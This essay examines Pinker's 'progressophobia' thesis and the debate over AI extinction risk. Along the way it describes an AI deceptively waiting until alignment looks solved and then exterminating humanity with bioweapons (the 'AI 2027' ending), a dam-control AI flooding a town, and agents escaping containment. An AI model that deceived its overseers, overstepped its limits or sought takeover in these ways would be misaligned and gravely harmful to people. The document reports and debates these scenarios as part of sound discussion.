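# Steven Pinker's "Progressophobia" and the Fear of AI Doom

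## What is progressophobia, and how does Pinker connect it to fears of AI?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker coined the word "progressophobia" in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) for intellectuals' dislike of the idea that life has improved and can go on improving. The book defends reason, science, humanism and progress, and relies heavily on graphs. In *Enlightenment Wars*, an essay he wrote a year later to answer critics, Pinker explained that he chose what to plot by starting with length of life, prosperity and education, then adding violence, state oppression, bigotry and happiness. He preferred measures that are hard to fudge, such as battle deaths for war and homicides for crime. He plotted whole series, which include setbacks such as the crime boom of the 1960s to 1980s and the American opioid epidemic. He argues that most people are better off than their ancestors on these measures,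 and that they owe this to people who applied knowledge to problems. He does not claim that everything improves for everyone, and he grants that the environment has not improved over the past 250 years and that solutions bring new problems.

The book also discusses existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Pinker rejects one in particular, "AI doom", the forecast that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who make this forecast usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Pinker doubts that AGI is even a coherent idea. Much of the worry concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Pinker's 2019 essay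 *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* gives the example of an AI that is assigned to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it.

The AI Futures Project published a fuller version of the forecast, a scenario called "AI 2027", in April 2025. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its "race" ending, in which a superintelligent AI waits until alignment looks solved, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He and Pinker argued about this in public in autumn 2026.

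### Why, according to Pinker, people think the world is getting worse

Chapter 4 of *Enlightenment Now*, "Progressophobia", begins with the sentence "Intellectuals hate progress." In an extract from the book, *The World Might Not Be As Disastrous As We Think It Is*, Pinker explains that they hate the idea of progress, not its fruits, since they use computers and want anaesthesia for surgery. He says they scorn the belief that people can improve the human condition by understanding the world, and call anyone who holds it a "Pollyanna" or a "Pangloss". Pinker stretches the term in *Enlightenment Wars*, where he calls people who dispute his data "progressophobes", although someone can be wrong about data without disliking progress. A reader who accepts all his data but still dreads the next century is not obviously a progressophobe in either sense.

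Ordinary people are gloomy too, at least about society. For more than two decades, more Europeans expected their own finances to improve in the coming year than to get worse, but more expected their country's economy to get worse than to improve. Pollsters call this the optimism gap. In almost every year from 1992 to 2015, most Americans said crime was rising, though violent crime fell steeply over that period.

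Pinker's explanation starts with the news. Journalists report things that happen, so they don't report that a war has not broken out. Bad things can happen quickly, while good things mostly take years and so never become a news event. The peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that a newspaper published once every fifty years would report the rise in life expectancy and leave out the celebrity gossip. Selective reporting can also distort statistics. In a passage that the blog Rise With Drew quotes, Pinker observes that if reporters cover every year in which a problem worsens and skip the years in which it eases, readers will mistake a falling trend for a rising one.

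This diet of news skews people's sense of risk through what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic usually works. Someone who remembers more pigeons than orioles is right to think that pigeons are more common in cities. But it fails when an example comes to mind for a reason other than frequency, such as being recent or gory. Tornadoes kill about 50 Americans a year and asthma kills more than 4,000, yet people rank tornadoes as the more common cause of death.

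In the extracts on MindBlog (2018), Pinker says he became convinced that availability was only part of the explanation when many readers did not believe his earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which documented a long decline in violence. He argues that the deepest cause is negativity bias, the tendency to notice, remember and weigh bad things more than good ones. He borrows a thought experiment from Tversky, in which you can imagine feeling perhaps a bit better than you do now, but there is no limit to how much worse you could feel. Pinker attributes this to a real asymmetry in life that follows from the law of entropy, since far more of the things that could happen today would leave you much worse off than much better off. He adds that people dread losses more than they look forward to gains, and that criticism hurts them more than praise pleases them.

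Pessimism also earns prestige. Pinker cites experiments in which a critic who pans a book seems more competent than one who praises it. In *Progress*, another adaptation of the chapter, he repeats the financial writer Morgan Housel's remark that pessimists sound as if they want to help you and optimists as if they want to sell you something. Unlike the other causes, which would make anyone gloomy, prestige applies to intellectuals in particular. Pinker allows that some pessimism has a good source, because people now care about bullying and distant civil wars that earlier generations ignored, and they mistake their higher standards for a worse world.

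### How well the evidence for the biases holds up

Headline trials at the website Upworthy provide a good test of the appetite for bad news. Its editors used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 of these randomised trials, covering about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million showings and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, around fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Because the story stayed the same within each trial, the difference came from the wording. But the effect is small. Visitors clicked on roughly 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word added three or four clicks per 10,000 showings. The trials also measured only what people click on, not what they come to believe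 about the world.

Pinker bases his claim that news has grown gloomier on a count of words. According to Rise With Drew, the data scientist Kalev Leetaru scored every article in the *New York Times* from 1945 to 2005 by tallying words such as "good" and "horrific". The paper grew gloomier from the early 1960s to the early 1970s, recovered slightly in the 1980s and 1990s, and then grew gloomier again in the new century. Such counts are crude, and a gloomier paper might only reflect gloomier events. Pinker answers that well-being rose over the same decades. That is a fair answer for the subjects his graphs cover, but they cover only part of what newspapers write about.

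In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, Corns (2018) argues for rejecting the general principle of negativity bias, that bad things have more causal power than good ones, while acknowledging that it is widely accepted. Narrower findings could still be true without it, for example that people mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning it. But Pinker needs a broader principle, because he extends the bias from moods and losses to opinions about the state of the world, and then to forecasts of extinction.

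### From gloomy news to the end of the world

He takes that last step in chapter 19 of the book and in a 2018 newspaper essay that he adapted from it. He begins the essay by pointing out that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilisation ends. When a forecaster gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of some unprecedented catastrophe, the number therefore expresses how confident the forecaster feels. Pinker thinks these numbers tend to be too high, for the reasons he gives in chapter 4: availability, negativity, and a market in which people who prophesy disaster look responsible while measured people look complacent.

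Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so availability can't depend on memory here. Pinker suggests that people imagine scenarios instead. If two scenarios are equally easy to picture, people may treat them as equally probable, and the more disasters they can picture, the likelier they think it is that something terrible will happen. Stories have made such disasters easy to picture. Prometheus, Icarus, Faust and Frankenstein all overreach and suffer for it, and Hollywood has made more than 250 films about the end of the world.

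In the 2019 essay, Pinker calls the modern version of these stories "tech prophecy". He finds an early example in Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1950 that machines able to learn would not be obliged to make the decisions people wanted. Pinker argues that such prophets forget that societies have laws, norms and institutions that can tame a technology. He recalls the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum telling a graduate class that included Pinker in 1976 to stay away from speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance.

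Pinker himself applies the causes he gives for progressophobia to fear of AI, but he does not use the word when he explains that fear in his 2018 and 2019 essays, or in the part of *Enlightenment Wars* that deals with AI. Calling fear of AI a case of progressophobia therefore extends his term slightly. His emphasis is different in the 2026 exchange. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and insists that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. In November he recalled that he had expressed scepticism about such scenarios in *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, who had complained that Pinker kept explaining the fear by the sort of people who hold it, was not satisfied. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

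The debate is heated partly because people conflate three claims by Pinker that need separate answers. He claims that biases and old stories lead people to expect doom, that this is a reason to trust their forecasts less, and that doom forecasts do harm, for instance by making people fatalistic or distracting them from climate change and nuclear war. Any of these could be true without the others, since a biased person can still be right and a correct warning can still depress people.

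In chapter 4, Pinker could use crime statistics to show that Americans were wrong about crime, and then use the biases to explain why. No comparable statistics exist for whether AI will cause extinction. The biases may explain a mistaken fear of AI, but someone has to show by other means that the fear is mistaken. Pinker concedes this when he writes that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real". His point that subjective probabilities express confidence also applies to low estimates of AI doom, such as one in a million. He does have direct arguments about how intelligent machines would behave, as well as the record of earlier doomsday predictions, which is closer to statistical evidence.

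### The Y2K bug and other doomsdays that did not come

Pinker's favourite case is the Y2K bug. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, expecting their programs to be obsolete by 2000. Many were still running in the 1990s, and computer scientists warned that at midnight on 1 January 2000 they would interpret the year as 1900 and crash. People expected bank balances to vanish, planes to fall from the sky and missiles to launch. President Bill Clinton told Americans that they could not shut their eyes as they would during the scary part of a summer film. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on reprogramming. Pinker, who had once programmed in assembly language and doubted the warnings, was in New Zealand when the date changed there, and nothing happened. He considers the possibility that AI will annihilate humanity a 21st-century version of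 the bug.

Pinker rejects the obvious explanation that nothing happened because programmers had spent years fixing the code. He compares them to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. Many countries and small businesses, he says, made no preparations and had no problems either. Very few programs both contained the bug and did the kind of arithmetic on the current year that would trigger it.

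Pinker is right to compare those who prepared with those who did not, but he names no countries and gives no failure rates. The two groups also differed in other ways. A country that spent little may have had fewer old mainframes, and a small firm could receive repaired software from its supplier without doing anything itself. The comparison suggests that the wildest predictions were wrong and that some of the money was probably wasted. It does not show that a large bank could safely have left its programs alone, and Pinker says that some software needed updating (a program on his laptop gave the date as "Jan. 1, 19100").

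If the Y2K repairs made little difference, experts frightened themselves needlessly. But if the repairs prevented serious failures, experts gave a warning in time, and people who fear AI can cite Y2K as readily as Pinker can. The programmers of the 1990s also had an easier problem than anyone working on AI alignment, because they knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could set a computer's clock forward to test a repair.

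Pinker's long list of doom predictions includes Y2K and goes back to the Hebrew prophets and the Book of Revelation. His strongest cases are the modern predictions of mass starvation and exhausted resources, because the forecasters gave reasons that turned out to be wrong. Farming improved, and birth rates fell as countries grew richer. When a resource became scarce, its price rose, so people used less of it, dug deeper or found a substitute. The forecasters had left out how people adjust. Someone who hears a new forecast of technological catastrophe has good grounds to ask whether it leaves out the same thing, and that is enough to justify starting out sceptical about AI doom.

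The record of failed doomsday predictions does not justify confidence that the forecast is wrong. Nobody would be alive to read a record that included a correct prediction of extinction. A run of failures is also weak evidence against a forecast that gives disaster a modest probability. If ten independent dangers each had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, humanity would still survive all ten about 35% of the time. Alexander's own figures imply that AI will probably not wipe out humanity, so humanity's survival would hardly refute him. The record also mixes false alarms with warnings that people acted on. Pinker lists atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole among the global challenges that the world has already dealt with, but a tally that counts every disaster that never came as a false alarm would include both.

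## Does progressophobia explain who fears AI?

If Pinker is right that availability bias, negativity bias and the rewards for sounding grave lead people to predict too many disasters, listeners should give each prediction less weight. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation. It is meant to lower your confidence in a belief by explaining why people hold it, without addressing the reasons they give. How far your confidence should fall depends on how often biased people raise false alarms.

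Suppose there are 1,000 new technologies, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous. Experts warn against 18 of the 20 dangerous ones (90%). If the experts are badly biased, they also warn against 588 of the 980 harmless ones (60%). Only 18 of their 606 warnings are then justified, so a warning should raise your estimate of the chance that a technology is dangerous from 2% to only about 3%. Less biased experts might warn against the same 18 dangerous technologies but only 98 of the harmless ones (10%). In that case 18 of 116 warnings are justified, and a warning should raise your estimate to about 15.5%.

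Bias therefore makes the alarm nearly useless as evidence, so hearing it should barely change your estimate of the danger. If 200 of the 1,000 technologies were dangerous instead of 20, an alarm from the biased experts would raise your estimate only from 20% to about 27%. The bias doesn't tell you what your initial estimate should be, so Pinker has to argue separately that AI doom was very unlikely to begin with. The same bias would also weaken the alarmists' case, because a thousand alarmists who all share it are not much better evidence than one.

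The example also treats a warning as a bare signal, like a smoke alarm, whereas people who warn about AI give arguments. If a nervous engineer predicts that a bridge will fall and shares the calculations, you can check them, and the engineer's nervousness has no bearing on whether the calculations are correct. Debunking has more force when nobody can fully check the argument and much depends on judgement, as is often the case with forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

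### Critics who accept the progress

If progressophobia explained the fear of AI, people who fear AI would tend to deny or dislike progress. Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk, does neither in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, which goes through part of Pinker's chapter 19 almost sentence by sentence. Torres accepts that violence has declined and that life has improved on many measures, but argues that the risk of catastrophe has also grown, because technologies that can do great harm as well as good are becoming more powerful and easier to obtain. The two trends are compatible, just as a country can grow richer every year while it builds more nuclear weapons. Many of the people Torres defends do not hate progress either, and expect far more from technology than Pinker does, including an end to disease and ageing. Pinker regards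 those hopes as science fiction too.

Torres also accuses Pinker of misusing quotations. In the chapter, Pinker quotes the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", which lends people's lives historical meaning. Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he does not deny that an ecological apocalypse threatens. In a 2019 email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Pinker replied that he had used the quotations as "apt sayings", without attributing any position to the people quoted. Zencey had agreed in their correspondence that apocalyptic thinking is seductive, but had added "that doesn't make it wrong". Pinker's defence of the quotation is fair, but Zencey's addition is more important, because an idea can be both seductive and true.

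Torres makes a more serious charge against Pinker's claim that biases inflate experts' estimates of extreme risks. According to Torres, the pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that Pinker cites for it discuss the statistics of terrorist attacks and mention neither availability nor negativity. Torres adds that people who study existential risk know and write about these biases, though knowing about a bias does not reliably remove it. Other biases lower the estimates, including overconfidence and what the philosopher Günther Anders called "apocalyptic blindness", an inability, caused by belief in progress, to imagine that history could end badly. If optimistic experts reassured the public about 90% of the harmless technologies in the example but also about 60% of the dangerous ones, their reassurance would lower the 2% chance of danger only to about 1.3%. Neither Pinker nor Torres measures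 which set of biases is stronger for AI.

According to Torres's *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), virtually everyone believed that humanity was indestructible for nearly all of Western history. If so, the ancient prophets on Pinker's list were not forecasting extinction. A bias as old as the species also cannot by itself explain why fear of extinction by machines has spread only recently. Pinker can answer that people are applying an old bias to a new subject. That is plausible, but then developments in AI must also be part of the explanation.

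In the same email, Pinker suggested a motive. He wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning people about AI, so a book that dismissed the threat endangered that career. One could equally say that Pinker has a reputation for defending progress to protect, but neither motive affects whether his footnote supports his sentence.

The charge of Luddism, or hostility to machines, fits no better. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had likened the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that this was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out the need to control the fission reaction. He noted that Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Norbert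 Wiener, who all understood computing, had also raised concerns.

Pinker avoids Etzioni's mistake, observing in chapter 19 that the people who warn of high-tech dangers are often scientists and technologists. This makes his account of progressophobia harder to apply to them. Russell has a debunking explanation of his own. When a prominent report by AI researchers declared without evidence that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, he suspected that the researchers were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

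### A pessimist who changed his mind

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is a harder case for both sides because he admits that he is gloomy by nature. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (2018), he agrees with Pinker's facts, his interpretation of them and most of his policies, but says he looks at much the same scene and is terrified. He imagines a book published in 1923 about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. The sober prediction then would have been continued improvement. The book's author might concede that some freak event could undo everything, but point out how much would have to go wrong at once. Antisemites would have to take over nearly all of Europe, prove extraordinarily competent, and set out to exterminate the Jews instead of harassing them, and the Jews would have to be unable to escape.

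Aaronson chose this case with hindsight, so it can't show how often good trends end in catastrophe. But it shows that a book can be right about every trend it reports and still give no warning of what comes next. Pinker does not claim that progress is guaranteed.

Aaronson's pessimism did not at first extend to AI. In the review, he wrote that he had spent years around people who considered AI alignment humanity's most pressing problem, and that he strongly disagreed. He accepted that AI could be a threat, but thought that more ordinary dangers, such as authoritarianism and climate change, were much nearer. In 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI. When an interviewer later titled a podcast with him "Against AI Doomerism", he remarked in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his views were a bit more complicated than that.

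By September 2026 Aaronson was much more alarmed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say there would be plenty of warning signs before AI took over. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, AI would solve famous mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. He now says that "the wild prophecies have come true", and that he is only applying the sceptics' own test. In a passage that the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reposted under the same title, Aaronson adds that the Singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI, seems to him to have started already. He does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

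His temperament cannot explain this change, because he was just as gloomy in 2018, when he ranked AI below other dangers. His work at OpenAI may have influenced him, but he had already spent years among worried people without agreeing with them. Most likely, as he says, he changed his mind because AI did things that he and his colleagues had named in advance as reasons to worry. Those events are better evidence that AI is powerful than that it will kill everyone, and he gives no probability of extinction in the post.

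### Who worries now

In his 2019 email, Pinker wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the threat, and pointed to a list of them, which included Russell, and a survey in his book. When Torres objected, Pinker replied that Russell had also written that there were reasons for optimism. In an article later that year, Russell made clear that he considers the risk serious.

AI researchers as a group do not dismiss the risk either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Someone who answers 10% is not dismissing the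 risk, but still thinks the disaster probably won't happen. The question also combined extinction with outcomes that people would survive, and worried researchers may have been more willing to fill in the survey.

People inside the companies say similar things. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI kills everyone at above 10%. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Some commentators suspect that the companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are, or to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander answers that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

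The people who fear AI include many who build or study it for a living, and progressophobia in Pinker's original sense does not describe them. The biases behind it could still affect them, since an engineer who loves technology can also misjudge a vivid danger.

Pinker's case is stronger if it rests on how worried people find and influence one another. In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that the community of people who worry about AI overlaps with parts of the Rationality and effective altruism communities, and shares a bad habit of thought with them. Those two overlapping movements try to reason more carefully and to do good more effectively. People who already fear AI have a reason to join a safety team, so agreement within a team may mostly reflect who applied. Once they join, they could lose friends and standing by doubting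 the danger, much as a member of a group that laughs at doomers might be embarrassed to admit the danger.

The bad habit he had in mind was building long chains of abstract reasoning on doubtful assumptions. This is partly an objection to the argument itself, and it has some merit. If a forecast depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, all five will happen only about a third of the time. But this calculation makes the forecast look weaker than it is if several routes lead to the same disaster, and the only way to find out whether they do is to examine the steps.

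In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong, the Rationality community's main forum, Valentine (2025) proposes a test of whether the fear of AI doom feeds on itself. Valentine suspects that talk of doom works like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise endlessly, and that AGI will therefore always seem imminent. Valentine does not deny that AI has advanced, and asks only that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Aaronson's account of 2026 suggests that it will feel very different. That would count against the idea that only the mood changes, but it would not show that doom is near.

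### The quarrel of autumn 2026

Pinker's habit of explaining the fear of AI by the kind of people who have it started his quarrel with Alexander. On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. The same day, he complained that Pinker's main contribution had been to make or repeat claims that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", or that people with "unconventional lifestyles" could not be trusted.

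In his open letter of 26 September, Pinker declined to debate. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and depends on who is in the audience. He had done only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. If money was to be involved, he thought they should bet on checkable predictions. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called Alexander names. He described his own contribution as a set of arguments and listed four, on such matters as what intelligence is.

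Pinker's denial answers only part of the complaint, because Alexander was speaking for a group that Pinker had commented on. Pinker had written that AI dystopias project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, blamed their communities' habits of thought, and attributed Torres's criticism to Torres's career. The first remark also makes a claim about machines and can be judged by whether that claim is right, but the remark about Torres makes no such claim.

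Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He joked that he had proposed it because California law forbids duels. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He promised to deal with the four arguments before impugning Pinker's honour. On the first argument, he accused Pinker of repeatedly doubting that the next generation of AI would be much better than the last.

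On 23 November Pinker published a much longer essay. He titled its opening section "Really? Really?" and placed the title just above the passage from "AI 2027" in which the AI exterminates humanity. He noted that 2027, the year its authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away, but granted that their median dates were later. The scenario has the AI kill people in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would be evidence against its timetable but would not settle whether the killing will happen. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, scored the dispute two and a half points to one in Pinker's favor. It also made the serious point that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

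### What a one-in-five chance of extinction means

Much of the remaining disagreement is about probability estimates, such as Alexander's one in five to one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points", a sharper version of Pinker's 2018 complaint that they only reflect confidence.

Alexander could accept that description. Many people who give probabilities for unique events are reporting a degree of confidence and don't claim to have counted anything. The dispute is over whether such a report is worth hearing. It can be, if the forecaster has a track record. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about 20 of them should happen, and anyone can check. Pinker himself uses odds for a unique event when he remarks that Alexander's odds of extinction are higher than Marco Rubio's of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links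 to a betting market. But that market pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, and it will pay out in 2028. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and success at forecasting elections may not carry over to a danger with no precedent.

Pinker's objection does not supply a low estimate to replace the high ones. He concluded in 2018 that "all we know is that very bad things can happen". Torres replied that this is enough to justify spending modest sums on finding out more. Torres also pointed out that Pinker's examples of such probabilities were all one in a hundred or lower, whereas an informal survey of experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had produced a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100. That figure is also a report of confidence, so it does not answer Pinker's objection, but it shows that his examples did not reflect what these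 experts believed.

The numbers can also mislead people who hear them. Dean Valentine (2026) writes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that on LessWrong, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means roughly that it seems unlikely but far from impossible. Most people meet probabilities in weather forecasts, polls and the odds of surviving surgery, where somebody has followed a known procedure, so they assume that an AI researcher who gives a figure has followed one too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of your portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed, which would make you angry even if the guess had been sincere.

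## Is superintelligence a coherent idea, and would it seek power?

Pinker also argues that AI doom is a confused idea, regardless of why people believe it. In his view, intelligence is a collection of separate skills, so an AI can't simply have more of it. He also thinks the physical world and the need for human help would limit any AI. People expect a clever machine to want power, he says, only because they are thinking of humans, who evolved by competing. Russell, Aaronson and Alexander have replied to him, and AI has advanced a great deal since he first made the case.

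### Whether an AI can have more intelligence

In his 2019 essay, Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People are good at finding food and charming mates. Computers don't need to charm mates, but they can simulate the climate, which people can't do. Pinker thinks the doom scenarios instead treat intelligence as a potion that humans have more of than animals and AI will have more of than humans.

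Pinker sharpened the argument in June 2022, during debate over what larger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which he defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For example, a basketball strategy is intelligent if you want to win and stupid if you want to throw the game, and it may suit professional rules but not college ones. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI research will produce "just better and better gadgets".

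Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, replied that this confuses a strategy with the system that comes up with it. The same player can work out how to play under either set of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. That suggests defining general intelligence as the range of situations in which one system can find good strategies. General intelligence in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require omniscience.

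Russell thinks the danger doesn't depend on there being a single scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in 2019 that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees. He called this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, since they survive only because people let them.

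Russell explained what a more general machine would involve when he debated Pinker on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Programs already beat everyone at Go, but a Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred moves at a time in a game that lasts a couple of hundred moves. In real life, much is hidden and people learn the rules as they go. A person has about 600 muscles, can move each perhaps ten times a second, and makes plans that last for years, which adds up to trillions of movements. Russell said AI researchers look for methods that still work when they drop one of Go's restrictions, rather than starting afresh with every new game. If they managed to drop them all, a general or a chief executive facing the resulting system might be as baffled as Go champions are now.

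Pinker answered that these comparisons assume anything smarter than people will compete with them. That is a fair objection to predicting our fate from the chimpanzees', but it is about motives. The comparison with chimpanzees still shows that one species can be smarter than another in a way that matters, even if the smarter one is worse at some tasks.

Pinker's critics also drew an argument from his own views on IQ. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this *g*. Pinker defends *g* as a measure, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why it should not extend well beyond the human range. Pinker replied, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), that *g* only measures differences among people. He wrote that cars with powerful engines also tend to have good sound systems,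 so a magazine can give each car an overall score, but an engineer couldn't use that score to work out how to build a "supervehicle". He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone would recognise. But no kind of body produces flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength together, and scaling up steroids wouldn't produce them either.

Aaronson replied that this was a big change of position, because he had understood Pinker to mean that nobody could even recognise superintelligence. A square circle is incoherent, whereas a perpetual motion machine is coherent but presumably can't exist. If superintelligence is like Superman, the question is whether it can exist, and Aaronson saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit. The width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply kept them small, and our ancestors didn't survive by being good at algebraic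 number theory. Asking whether superintelligence can exist is a better way to put the disagreement, because evidence can help answer that question.

Alexander appealed to such evidence in October 2026. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will eventually surpass people. He added that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Psychologists have found a similar general factor across animal species. Alexander's argument requires only that the abilities rise together, so it would still hold if Pinker objected, as he did about cars, that an overall score explains nothing about the mechanism.

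Alexander's conclusion doesn't quite follow, though, because models could improve every year without ever reaching human level at everything. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but answers that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling just below human ability. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, make a similar point in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They write that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go suits machines unusually well, since a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear.

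In a passage of his September letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker still maintains that any intelligent system is good at solving some problems and not others. That may well be true, but such a system could still be better than people at nearly every problem that matters.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson had no definition of superintelligence in the June 2022 debate, so he gave the example of a computer simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. It would do a year of Einstein's thinking in under nine hours. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of one another, and suggests that they would soon be the main intellectual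 force on earth. He doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He means the example to show that superintelligence makes sense as an idea to anyone who, like Pinker, thinks the mind is a kind of computation.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction, and thinking faster would only have brought him to that opinion sooner. Pinker also doubted that speed would help science much. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, a computer that checks them one by one a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Scientists also have to wait for results from particle accelerators and clinical trials, and thinking faster would not shorten the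 wait.

Aaronson called Pinker's point about search a "switcheroo". The simulated Einstein already has Einstein's gift for finding a promising theory without checking all the others, and the computer then speeds him up. Whatever took the real Einstein ten years would take the simulation less than four days, however many theories there are. Aaronson is right, since Pinker's objection applies to a machine that searches blindly.

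It is less clear how much Einstein would have discovered with a thousand years to think. Aaronson allows that Einstein might not have discovered much more than he did, but considers that a radical assumption. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who sided with Pinker, imagined speeding up a conservative scientist of 1910 who rejected atoms and relativity, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day, but didn't think anyone could be confident about what would have come after general relativity.

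The wait for experiments is a stronger objection, but it matters more in some subjects than in others. Mathematicians need hardly any experiments. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, so a good enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years early. Researchers can't hurry a drug trial in the same way, because they have to give patients the drug and see what happens.

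### What Pinker said AI could not do

In 2019 Pinker wrote that AI systems were nowhere near general intelligence. He said they could handle only problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, huge training sets, a precise measure of success, an unchanging environment and no need for step-by-step reasoning. This was mostly fair of AI at the time. In the 2020 debate he went further, saying that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, had in some ways "already hit the wall". If you asked a digital assistant for nearby fast food that wasn't McDonald's, it gave you a list of McDonald's. Russell was nearly as doubtful. He expected perhaps another decade of progress before it stalled, unless researchers brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge.

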